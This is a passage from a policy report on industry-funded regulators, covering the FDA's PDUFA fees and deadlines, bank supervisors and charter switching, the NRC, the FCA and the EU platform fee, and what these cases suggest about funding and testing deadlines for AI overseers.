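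The drug counts here are close estimates from the published percentages, which are rounded. The odds of a problem are the number of drugs that had one divided by the number that did not. In the corrected data, about 13 of the 88 near-deadline drugs had a problem and 75 did not, for odds of 0.173. Among the others, about 11 had a problem and 215 did not, for odds of 0.051. Dividing 0.173 by 0.051 gives an odds ratio of 3.4.

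| Version | Near a deadline, with a serious problem | At other times, with a serious problem | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | About 14 of 97 | 6 or 7 of 216 | 5.0 to 5.9 |
| Corrected, July 2008 | About 13 of 88 | 11 or 12 of 226 | 3.1 to 3.4 |

The corrections reduced the ratio by about two-fifths, mostly by adding about five problem drugs to the comparison group. An odds ratio of 3.4 from these counts has a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, of roughly 1.5 to 7.9. If four of the 13 near-deadline drugs had not received a warning or been withdrawn, the interval would have included 1, meaning no difference. The corrected data still point to a link, but the finding depends on about 25 drugs.

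In the 2012 paper, Carpenter, Jacqueline Chattopadhyay and others first used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review. After PDUFA took effect, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chances had fallen twelvefold. Before the law, there was no such peak at six months.

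Standard drugs showed the same pattern. When their deadline went from 12 months to 10 in 1997, the peak in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth. This is strong evidence that the deadlines changed the timing of decisions, because an unrelated trend would be unlikely to shift in the same way at the same time.

Carpenter and colleagues then studied safety problems in 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onwards, controlling for the disease each drug treated, its novelty, its priority status, the year and the company's experience with the FDA. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. These drugs also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. The standard errors imply ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the size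 of both those effects is very uncertain.

Some drugs may have been harder for reviewers to judge. Reviewers might approve an easy application well before the deadline but spend until the last few weeks on a drug with worrying side effects. That drug would be more likely to need a warning later, even if the deadline had done no harm. The control variables only partly account for this, since they do not measure reviewers' doubts about a drug. But Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before PDUFA, and found similar results. A difficult drug should have taken longer in both periods, so difficulty is a less convincing explanation.

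Some evidence also suggests how deadlines could cause harm. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff said they lacked time to debate applications, and inspectors found that deadlines encouraged a rush to finish labels. The FDA was less likely to consult its outside advisory committees about drugs under deadlines than about earlier drugs. It seemed to consult them even less often about drugs approved just before a deadline, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

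### Whether faster reviews made drugs less safe overall

Deadlines could make a few hurried decisions worse even if faster review did little harm on average. Grabowski and Wang tested the average effect of faster review using 293 drugs that the FDA approved between 1992 and 2002. They counted reports of serious adverse events, such as hospitalisation or death, during each drug's first years on the US market, and adjusted for sales, patients' age and sex, the type of drug and other factors.

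Shorter reviews did not lead to significantly more reports of serious harm. In one version of the model, cutting a review by a year was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug per year, but this result disappeared when the model gave less weight to a few very long reviews. The analysis also showed no general rise in reported harm after PDUFA took effect.

However, Grabowski and Wang found that a drug already on sale in another country for a year had about 20 fewer serious reports annually in the US than a drug launched first in the US. The average was 60. Foreign patients' experience had presumably warned US regulators and doctors about some of the risks.

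Grabowski and Wang's main result holds this foreign experience constant. But faster US reviews were one reason companies began launching more drugs in the US first. By the Chamber's figures, 70% of new medicines won their first approval abroad when Congress passed PDUFA, and about 70% now win it in the United States. So part of the harm from faster reviews may appear in Grabowski and Wang's result for foreign launches rather than in their result for review time.

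The economist Mary Olson reached a less favourable conclusion in *The Risk We Bear* (2008), which found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious reactions, including hospitalisations and deaths. An earlier paper by Olson had found the same for drugs from the first half of the 1990s. Like Grabowski and Wang, Olson relied on the FDA's database of voluntary reports. Doctors report only some of the harm they see, often cannot tell whether a drug caused it, and may report more readily on a new drug. Because careful researchers reached opposite results from similar data, neither result should carry much weight alone.

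Other researchers compared drugs approved before and after 1992. Berndt and colleagues found no change in the proportion withdrawn for safety reasons. The GAO found a small increase, from about 3.1% of drugs approved between 1985 and 1992 to about 3.5% of those approved between 1993 and 2000. With a few hundred drugs in each period, one or two more withdrawals could produce such an increase.

*Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) followed drugs for longer and also counted black-box warnings. It covered drugs approved from 1975 to 2009. Within 16 years of approval, about 21 in 100 drugs from before PDUFA had received a new black-box warning or left the market, compared with about 27 in 100 later drugs. The increase fits the theory that faster review let more dangerous drugs through, but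 it would also have happened if the FDA had become quicker to notice harm or more willing to issue warnings.

In *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (2020), Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim found that the share of new approvals supported by at least two pivotal trials, the main studies of whether a drug works, fell from 81% in 1995–1997 to 53% in 2015–2017. The typical number of patients in these trials hardly changed.

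This decline may matter more for capture than the faster reviews, because it concerns how much proof companies must supply. Yet fees are only one possible cause. The 1997 law that renewed PDUFA also allowed the FDA to rely on a single trial, and companies were developing more drugs for cancer and rare diseases, which are harder to test in several large trials. The law is still an example of how renewal gives the industry an opportunity to seek other changes. Congress cannot easily reject a bill that pays for most of the FDA's drug reviewers, so other provisions attached to it have a good chance of passing.

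### What patients gained

Slow reviews also harm patients, who go without drugs that would have helped them. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, estimated that faster access to drugs under PDUFA saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. It estimated that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000 life-years.

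The researchers calculated the life-years gained by converting an estimated economic gain of $14 billion to $31 billion at a rate that works out to $100,000 per life-year, not by counting patients who lived longer. Of this gain, $7 billion to $11 billion was extra value for drug companies. Consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion, equivalent to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years at the same rate.

Consumers' lowest estimated gain is therefore only slightly above the highest estimated loss. The loss is probably overstated for the withdrawn drugs, because the researchers attributed all the harm from those drugs to PDUFA, but it omits harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. On these figures PDUFA probably helped patients overall, though by much less than a comparison of 310,000 with 56,000 suggests. A deadline can therefore make some decisions worse while the programme does good overall,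 which in Moss and Carpenter's terms would be weak capture at most.

### Deadlines, staff and who pays

PDUFA gave the FDA deadlines, more staff and a new source of money at the same time. People who cite the FDA as a warning about industry funding often treat these as a single change.

The strongest evidence is about deadlines. Every drug in the two studies of near-deadline approvals was reviewed under a system that relied on fees, so the fees cannot explain why drugs approved just before a deadline did worse than the others. The studies are convincing evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions, but less certain evidence that the rush made those decisions worse.

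More staff seems to explain much of the extra speed. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), by Carpenter, Michael Chernew and others, concluded that the number of FDA staff affected approval times far more than whether fees or taxes paid them. Consistent with this, the 2012 paper found that each additional employee in the FDA's drug centre was associated with about a 0.1% higher chance of approval in any given month. The effect per employee is small, but the centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. If tax-funded staff speed up reviews as much as fee-funded staff do, a legislature could get faster reviews without charging the industry.

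None of the studies isolates how the source of funding affects safety. Comparing drugs from before and after 1992 captures the combined effect of the changes in funding, deadlines and staffing, along with anything else that happened in those years. Separating them would require a regulator with similar deadlines and staff but no industry money, or one that charged fees and had no deadlines. Many drug regulators abroad also charge fees, but differences in their laws and markets make comparison difficult.

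Comparing FDA decisions on applications with and without a fee could reveal favouritism towards paying applicants, but it would miss any general leniency towards the industry. In 2025, about 43% of applications, measured in full-fee equivalents, came with no fee, mostly because the drug treated a rare disease or came from a small business. But the FDA depends on the industry's fees as a whole, so its reviewers have no special reason to be stricter with an applicant who did not pay.

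The source of the money may still matter indirectly, because the industry agreed to the fees in return for deadlines, which let companies influence how long reviewers spent on each drug without bribing or threatening them. But patients' groups also wanted faster decisions, and many patients benefited. Showing capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition would require evidence that the industry had pushed the deadlines away from the public interest, and the studies do not provide it.

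### The 2025–26 renewal talks

The current fee law expires on 30 September 2027. The next version, PDUFA VIII, would run until 2032. RAPS, a society for regulatory affairs professionals, reports that the lobby group PhRMA represented drug manufacturers in the talks and another, BIO, represented biotechnology companies.

The FDA must also consult patients, consumers and health professionals, but it met the industry much more often. Its web page on the talks, *PDUFA VIII*, lists 57 sessions with industry between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026, and three with other groups up to 9 January. The industry sessions were split into working groups that negotiated finance, drug safety, manufacturing and other subjects. Patients' groups could comment on these subjects but had no seat in the working groups.

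Unlike most private meetings between a regulator and an industry, these sessions produced public minutes. The minutes for 24 February (FDA, 2026) name eight officials and seven industry negotiators, four of whom worked for drug companies (Vertex, Eli Lilly, Bayer and Alkermes). They give each side's main arguments but attribute them to "Industry" or "FDA", not to individual speakers. Outsiders can see what the companies asked for and later compare it with the final letter.

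#### The dispute over public money

The FDA proposed changing the trigger because missing it would cut off the fees that pay for about three-quarters of its drug reviews, even if the cause was a budget decision by Congress. According to *PDUFA VIII* (Gingery, 2026), the industry warned that the changes could make the FDA more dependent on fees. The companies that pay the fees were thus defending public funding against the agency that received it. This made financial sense, because they would probably have to pay more if Congress paid less.

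The industry did not win every argument about money. It asked the FDA to lower its reserve target to 9–11 weeks of spending. The FDA had already offered 10–12 weeks and refused to go lower, warning that a fall in fee income during a government shutdown could leave it short of money.

#### Staff cuts

The biggest dispute in the February minutes concerned the administration's staff cuts. The FDA dismissed many employees in 2025, and on 19 February 2026 the industry's negotiators learned that the agency had used fee money for part of the severance pay. They said that fees should pay for drug reviews and that severance was not an allowed use. They had supported the FDA's plan for a financial reserve because they expected the money to go towards hiring, or back to companies.

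The FDA answered that severance was a legal obligation and an allowed cost. It also argued that companies would benefit overall, since a smaller staff would let the agency lower the base amount for future fees. The industry replied that it had not asked for the cuts.

At the 19 February meeting, the industry also asked why payroll spending had risen in a year of staff cuts (Eglovitch, 2026, *PDUFA VIII*). Fee spending on payroll grew from $918 million in 2024 to $972 million in 2025. Staff time on drug reviews, measured in full-time equivalents (hours worked, not headcount), rose slightly overall but fell from 3,528 to 3,487 in the FDA's main drug centre. That centre filled only one of the four reviewer posts created for extra work that year. Unspent fee money rose from $297 million to $414 million.

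The FDA lost staff in 2025 even though it had drug companies' fees, because the government decided how many people it could employ. The same limit could apply to an industry-funded AI overseer, whose supporters argue that company money would pay for experts whom Congress will not fund.

#### The deal

The FDA's 2025 presentation on the fee talks promised "No discussion of policy", but the negotiators did discuss it. The Trump administration wanted companies to conduct more early drug trials in the United States, and the negotiators considered a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug on people overseas. By April 2026 the industry seemed to have used the talks to replace the proposed penalty with a $2 million fee cut for companies that did these first tests in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA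 policy* (2026). The change did not weaken safety rules.

According to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*, the minutes of 15 May show that technical talks had ended. The public could read the draft agreement from 14 August and comment until mid-October. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* says the FDA must review the comments and send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. Comments can still lead to changes, but anyone who wants one must ask the FDA to reopen an agreement that took months to negotiate. In November an FDA official said the midterm elections were unlikely to affect renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

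The draft would also let the FDA extend a review deadline once, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If Carpenter and colleagues are right about the harm from rushed approvals, an extension could give reviewers time to finish a label or consult outside experts without the review counting as late. If researchers later found that drugs with an extension had fewer safety problems than similar drugs approved just before the original deadline, that would strengthen the case against rushed approvals.

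### What carries over to AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined whether the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI. Under this approach, which they call approval regulation, a company must test a product to a minimum standard and obtain a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They concluded that simply copying the FDA's approach would work badly.

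Regulators would first have to define the product. A drug has a fixed chemical composition, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards after approval. One company may train the model and another build the application, so it may be unclear who should test what. Drug trials estimate known kinds of harm in a defined group of patients, whereas experts disagree about which harms an advanced model could cause and cannot reliably estimate how likely they are. A model may also harm people who never chose to use it, for example if someone used it to make a biological weapon.

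Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. They expect regulators to learn from lighter forms of oversight and from better testing methods, which could make a licensing system more workable later. Their argument concerns the whole approval system, so it is compatible with adopting some parts of PDUFA and not others.

PDUFA's financial design would transfer fairly easily to an AI overseer. The overseer could pool its fees and set its income by formula, so that approving a model earned it nothing extra. To preserve a balance between taxpayers and companies, Congress could allow the overseer to collect fees only while public funding covered a set percentage of its budget, rather than a fixed amount. But a rule that cut off fees whenever public funding fell would let a hostile Congress shut down testing by cutting its own contribution.

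Deadlines would be riskier for AI than for drugs. The FDA can miss its goal while the drug stays off the market. Under OpenAI's June plan, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a legal deadline. Testers who needed another two weeks would lose the chance to report a danger before release, so they would have even more reason than FDA reviewers to settle doubtful questions quickly. Hassabis's proposal gives testers at most 30 days before release, and they might have to test several models at once. An automatic extension when results are ambiguous would reduce the pressure, though companies would probably oppose it.

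An AI overseer would also be harder to evaluate. The 2008 study was possible because the public could see when the FDA received each drug, when it decided, and whether the drug later got a warning. An AI overseer could publish the same dates, along with the serious failures that users or outside testers found after each release. But the corrected study found only about 25 serious problems among 314 drugs over 13 years. With a few major AI releases a year, it could take decades to detect a similar effect from such records alone. Congress could learn more quickly by having a second team retest models soon after release, without a deadline. If that team often found dangers that the first had missed in the last days of a review, Congress would have good reason to allow more time.

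## Fee-funded regulators in banking, nuclear power and other fields

Unlike drug companies, which have no alternative to the FDA, American banks can choose their supervisor, and most of the available supervisors are funded mainly by bank fees. Banking is therefore the best field for studying what happens when firms can leave a regulator they fund. Nuclear operators, British financial firms, drug makers outside the United States and large online platforms also pay their regulators, but they have little or no choice of regulator.

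### Banks that choose their supervisor

A US commercial bank needs a charter, or licence to operate, from either the federal government or a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises federally chartered banks, called national banks, and their fees pay for almost its whole budget. State banking departments supervise state-chartered banks, and most of these departments charge fees too. The Federal Reserve also examines state banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, examines the rest. Neither agency charges commercial banks for examinations.

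Examiners give each bank a rating from 1 to 5, known as CAMELS after the six things it covers, such as capital and management. A 1 means they have no concerns. A 3 usually leads the supervisor to ask for changes, and a 4 or 5 can bring formal orders. A worse rating can also raise a bank's fees and insurance premiums, so banks can save money if their examiners are lenient.

Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, linked lenient supervision directly to the fees that banks pay. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, examined whether a bank can get a better rating by changing supervisor. About a third of national banks rated 3 received a better rating at their next examination if they kept their charter, compared with about two-thirds of those that switched to a state charter. Among state banks rated 3, about a third of those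 that kept their charter received a better rating, compared with about half of those that switched.

These figures could have an innocent explanation. Regulators are supposed to turn away unsound banks, so the banks that switch may be the healthier ones. Two regulators may also honestly disagree about a bank, which then moves to the one that rates it more highly.

To avoid this problem, Rezende used the differences between the fees that the OCC and the states charge, which give some banks a reason to switch that is unrelated to their health. Supervisors often charge badly rated banks more, so using actual fees would have brought the problem back. Rezende instead calculated what each bank would pay if fees depended only on its total assets. The fee schedules have minimum charges and sudden jumps, such as one at $50 million of assets in New York, which helped to separate the effect of fees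 from that of size.

By this method, switching in either direction raised a bank's chance of a rating of 1 or 2 to almost 100%. Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating, so their new supervisors had probably rated them too generously. The method assumes that fees affect ratings only by making banks switch. If higher fees also made a bank's existing supervisor more lenient, the estimate would mix the two effects.

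Colonial Bank is one example. It became a national bank in 2003, and the OCC rated it 2 in 2007. Colonial switched to a state charter in 2008, while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, and failed in 2009.

### Two examiners for the same bank

Both state and federal examiners can also review a bank that never changes its charter. A 1994 law led them to take turns examining healthy state banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. The schedule does not depend on how the bank is doing, so any average difference between state and federal ratings must come from the examiners.

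Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. If state and federal examiners had been equally strict, each would have made about half of the downgrades. Federal examiners made 62% of them, and 69% of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse. At Federal Reserve member banks, the federal share was 73%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal decisions.

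After a federal examination, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans. Some began adjusting their books in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived, so the study probably understates the gap.

Strict examiners are not always right, so the study also looked at what happened to the banks. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had higher rates of bank failure. A bank with a one standard deviation larger past gap between its state and federal ratings was about 40% more likely to fall into serious trouble later. Leniency did not vary randomly across states, so these links do not prove that it caused the failures.

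Fees are one difference between state and federal examiners, but there are several others:

- **The local economy.** State examiners were about 50% more lenient, relative to federal ones, when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher. They may have feared that a crackdown would cost jobs.
- **Skills.** States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.
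- **Later jobs.** States whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter. The study took this as a sign of better staff, and it counts against the idea that examiners were lenient in order to win jobs.
- **Bank size.** State examiners were about 30% more lenient towards banks one standard deviation larger.

The last result is consistent with a fee effect, because larger banks pay higher fees. But larger banks also employ more people, are harder to examine and can more easily afford to change charter. Agarwal and colleagues had no data on the fees each bank paid, so they could not separate these explanations.

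In the summary of an earlier version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. In the later text, they found no support for corruption as a cause. But their measures of corruption, which included convictions of public officials and rankings of state integrity, would not detect an honest department that worried about its budget.

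### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which regulated savings banks known as thrifts, depended heavily on fees from one large bank that was free to leave its supervision. According to the Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Washington Mutual paid the OTS at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12–15% of its revenue. The OTS oversaw about 765 thrifts in 2009. If its revenue was $200 million to $250 million, the others paid less than $300,000 each on average. Losing Washington Mutual would have cost the agency as much as losing more than a hundred ordinary thrifts.

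In 2005 Washington Mutual began replacing low-risk, 30-year fixed-rate home loans with high-risk mortgages that it could sell in bulk, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Over the next few years, examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision recorded hundreds of serious problems at the bank, but the agency did not force it to fix them. In an email the subcommittee later published, the head of the agency called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent".

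The FDIC could also act as a backup supervisor, but the OTS resisted its attempts, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. Washington Mutual had about $300 billion in assets when it failed in September 2008. If JPMorgan Chase had not taken it over, the failure would have used up the entire federal deposit insurance fund, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

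The OTS also gained from regulator shopping, in which a company picks the regulator it expects to be most lenient. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the OTS in 2007, after the OCC began examining its property appraisals more closely and the Federal Reserve criticised one of its riskier loan types.

Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and most of its thrifts passed to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) the following year. *The death of a regulator* found that supervision of the former OTS banks became stricter and their lending to small businesses rose by roughly 10%. The OCC is also funded by bank fees, so supervision improved without a change in who paid for it. The OTS's dependence on one bank, its need to attract other banks and its managers' attitudes may all have mattered.

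Dodd-Frank also made it harder for a troubled bank to change its charter, as the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) explains. The restriction mainly covers banks already under a formal order or a similar agreement with their regulator. Colonial left while its downgrade was still being prepared, so such a rule might not have stopped it. Other banks can still choose their charter, and Mullin (2019) reports that most switches since the crisis were by small banks moving from national to state charters.

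Supervisors that do not charge for examinations can also be weak. Three large banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023. The main federal supervisor of each was the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, neither of which charges for examinations. Both agencies commissioned reviews of their own part in the failures, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Tarullo (2026), a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, writes that nearly everyone put considerable blame on supervision. State banking departments, which do charge fees, shared responsibility for supervising these banks, so the failures are not evidence that fees are harmless.

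### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, except for certain activities that Congress funds. In recent years those companies have paid more than four-fifths of the budget. Applicants pay for reviews by the hour, at a little over $300 for most work. Owners also pay a yearly fee of roughly $5 million for each operating reactor. No other agency can license a US reactor, so an owner can avoid the yearly fee only by permanently closing the plant.

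One company, Constellation, runs about a fifth of the country's roughly 94 reactors and pays about the same share of the yearly reactor fees. But it cannot switch to another regulator, and Congress sets the NRC's total budget. If Constellation closed one reactor, the NRC would collect most of the lost fees from the other owners.

The best-known case of NRC leniency concerns the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 the commission's staff wanted reactors of its type shut down for inspection by the end of the year because similar plants had developed cracks, but they let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early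 shutdown.

Fear of losing the fee is unlikely to have caused this leniency towards a fee-paying company, because a plant that stops for an inspection keeps its licence and still owes its yearly fee. The staff seem to have been concerned about the owner's finances, and staff at a tax-funded agency might have been too.

The White House made the opposite complaint in a May 2025 order, which said that the NRC's hourly billing encouraged slow reviews and told the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months. But the NRC gains little from slow reviews, because Congress fixes its total budget. If it bills applicants for more hours, it collects less in yearly fees from existing reactors.

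Reactor owners cannot leave their regulator, but they can press Congress to limit its fees. A 2019 law, which the industry supported, capped the annual fee per reactor at its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. The cap limits how much more the NRC can collect from existing reactors if its work grows.

### British financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) decides each year how much funding it needs, then divides the cost among tens of thousands of firms according to the type and size of their business. A firm can avoid the charge only by giving up its regulated work in the UK or changing what it does.

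The FCA has to consult firms before it sets the fees, but it makes the final decision. For 2026/27 it proposed to raise its total funding requirement by 0.7%, the smallest rise in a decade, and its minimum and flat fees by 1% (Panayi, 2026, *FCA consults on increased fees amid AI plans*). The increase in total funding was below inflation, so the FCA would have less to spend in real terms. That could reflect pressure from firms, pressure from a government that wanted lighter regulation, or savings within the FCA.

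The FCA's most serious recent failure involved London Capital & Finance, a small firm that sold risky bonds and collapsed in 2019 owing about £237 million to more than 11,000 people. An independent review by Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge, found that the FCA had not looked at the firm's business as a whole and had mishandled warnings from outsiders. The firm's fees were a trivial part of the FCA's income, so fear of losing them cannot explain the failure.

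### Drug regulators in Europe, Britain and Australia

Several drug regulators rely more on fees than the FDA does. In 2022 Maryanne Demasi compared six drug regulators for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Fees supplied 96% of the budget at Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, 89% at the European Medicines Agency and 86% at Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, compared with 65% at the FDA as a whole.

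These three agencies also approved a larger share of new drugs than the FDA. That fits the theory that fees make regulators lenient, but approval rates are hard to compare. Companies often withdraw applications they expect to be refused, and agencies differ in how early they warn of a refusal. The agencies also receive different mixes of drugs, some of which another regulator has already approved.

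An agency with a higher fee share can still be the stricter one. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although its outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit unconvincing. That December the expert committee of the EMA, which has the higher fee share, recommended refusing the drug. One drug cannot settle whether fees influence decisions, but it shows that the fee share does not determine them.

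Europe also has a limited form of regulator shopping. Companies must apply to the EMA for approval of cancer drugs and certain other types of medicine. For many other medicines, a company that wants to sell in several EU countries can choose which national regulator leads the assessment, and that regulator earns fees for the work. In 2005, when the UK was still in the EU, a House of Commons committee warned that the MHRA competed with other European agencies for fee income and might lose sight of public health.

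This competition is weaker than competition between bank supervisors, because the other countries can object to the lead regulator's assessment. Britain left the EU system at the start of 2021, so the MHRA no longer competes for that work. In Australia, companies have no alternative to the national regulator, and the government approves the regulator's charges.

### The EU's fee on very large platforms

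Since 2023, the European Commission has charged the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act sets special duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the fee covers the Commission's spending on enforcing those duties. The Commission divides the cost among providers mainly by number of users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year, so a provider that made a loss that year pays nothing.

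Suppose supervision costs €50 million and three companies each run one platform. If one company's share exceeds its cap, the Commission charges the excess to the companies still below theirs.

| | Users | Share of the cost by users | Net income | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 200 million | €20 million | €100 billion | €50 million | €45 million |
| Company B | 200 million | €20 million | Loss | €0 | €0 |
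| Company C | 100 million | €10 million | €10 billion | €5 million | €5 million |

Company A has 40% of the users but pays 90% of the cost. Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* reports that Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, complained about this effect. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024. The Commission set its first fees in November 2023, and 0.05% of Meta's 2022 net income of $23.2 billion is also about €11 million, so the cap probably determined what Meta paid.

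Both companies challenged their 2023 fees in court, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions on procedural grounds. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission had put its method of counting users in annexes to the individual fee decisions. The method was an essential part of the fee, so it belonged in a delegated act, a type of general rule that the European Parliament and member states can block.

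The companies still had to pay, because the court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final so that the Commission could correct the method. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission could do this by amending its 2023 rules on fees. The judges did not decide whether it was fair to estimate user numbers from other companies' data (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*).

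Each side had two months and ten days to appeal on points of law. Without an appeal, the judgments became final in late November 2025, and the Commission's deadline to fix the method was about a year later. An appeal would have extended that deadline.

Despite the dispute, the Commission announced preliminary findings in October 2025 that both companies had broken the Act's transparency rules. But the fee is too new, and the Commission has finished too few cases, to tell whether the fee affects enforcement.

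### Leaving, concentration and who sets the amount

The cases differ in whether payers can leave, how much of the money comes from a few of them, and who sets the amount.

| Regulator | Can payers leave? | How concentrated are they? | Who sets the amount? | Evidence that fees bias decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC and state banking departments | Yes, if sound | Many banks, with some very large | The OCC; state law or the state regulator | Banks got better ratings after switching |
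| OTS, until 2011 | Yes | One bank paid 12–15% | The OTS | Strong signs, though other causes contributed |
| NRC | Only by closing the plant | One owner runs about a fifth of reactors | Congress sets the total; the NRC divides it | Leniency in one case, probably not because of fees |
| FCA | Only by giving up or changing the regulated business | Tens of thousands of firms | The FCA, after consultation | None clear |
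| EMA, MHRA and Australian regulator | Only for some EU applications | Many companies | Lawmakers or ministers | Unclear |
| European Commission, for platforms | Only by shrinking or leaving the EU market | A few profitable companies pay most | EU law and a Commission formula | Too early to tell |

The evidence of bias is strongest where fee payers could leave, and the regulator with the worst record also had the most to lose from a single departure. Six rows are far too few for a statistical test, and some of the pattern may arise because researchers have studied banks more closely than the other fields.

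Bank regulators that set their own fees still depend on the banks that pay them. *The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation*, beSpacific's summary of a law article, objects that these regulators escape control by Congress. But if the OTS had raised its fees to prepare for a large departure, it would have given other thrifts a reason to leave too.

### Competing private AI bodies

The private overseers that Dean Ball proposes for AI would resemble US bank supervisors more than any other regulator described here. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), the government could authorise any number of them, and they would compete on cost, technical standards and how they check compliance. A dissatisfied developer could move to another overseer, or leave the voluntary system and give up the legal protection it offers.

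Ball's bodies would also have far fewer payers than a bank regulator. If six frontier developers split evenly among three bodies, each body would have two main payers, and losing one would halve its income. Washington Mutual's departure, by comparison, would have cost the OTS at most 15% of its income.

Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But as Thomas pointed out, every member of a body would lose its protection if the government withdrew that body's authorisation. Officials might therefore tolerate a lenient body for years rather than expose several of the country's leading AI companies to lawsuits at once. Congress abolished the OTS only after Washington Mutual had failed.

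The bank evidence suggests at least two rules for such a system. A developer should not be able to switch bodies while its current one is investigating it, even before any formal finding, because Colonial left at that stage. The new body should also have to keep the old one's findings until it has repeated the tests. US regulators adopted a similar principle for bank ratings in 2009. The rating scale shared by all bank supervisors also helped researchers detect the bias. That comparison would be much harder if each body wrote its own technical standards, so the government would need to require all of them to use at least some of the same tests.

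### A body with three main payers

SAFA, the voluntary body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would not have to compete with another overseer, but no law would require its founders to pay.

If one payer supplies a share s of a regulator's income and then leaves, the others must increase their payments by a fraction s/(1 − s) to keep the budget the same. For the OTS, with s at 15%, every other thrift would have had to pay about 18% more. If SAFA's three founders paid equal amounts, s would be a third, and the other two would each have to pay 50% more. They might refuse or leave as well, since they would be paying for their own supervision while a rival avoided it. The regulator would probably also lose the departing company's engineers and its co-operation with tests.

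Publicity might deter the founders from resigning, because a founder that left just after a bad test result would attract far more attention than a bank changing its charter. This works only if outsiders learn of the result.

Making the fee compulsory would make SAFA more like the NRC, whose largest payer supplies a substantial share of its income but cannot withdraw the money. The three companies could still lobby for a low total, as reactor owners did when they won their fee cap. A law could set a minimum budget as well as a formula for dividing it. If the formula used profits, as the EU's cap does, an unprofitable developer could pay nothing even if it had one of the most dangerous models. Thomas's levy on computing would avoid this.

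## Who comments on proposed rules and whose comments change them

A company can influence a regulator without paying it if the regulator hears from that company most often. Most of the 2026 plans for frontier AI would have the overseer consult developers regularly. The best evidence on this kind of contact comes from US federal agencies, because the notice-and-comment procedure leaves a public record of drafts, comments and final rules.

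That record helps show who takes part in a consultation and, separately, whose participation changes the rule. A company may send most of the comments on a rule without changing it, while one good letter from a small group may lead the agency to rewrite a clause.

### Who takes part

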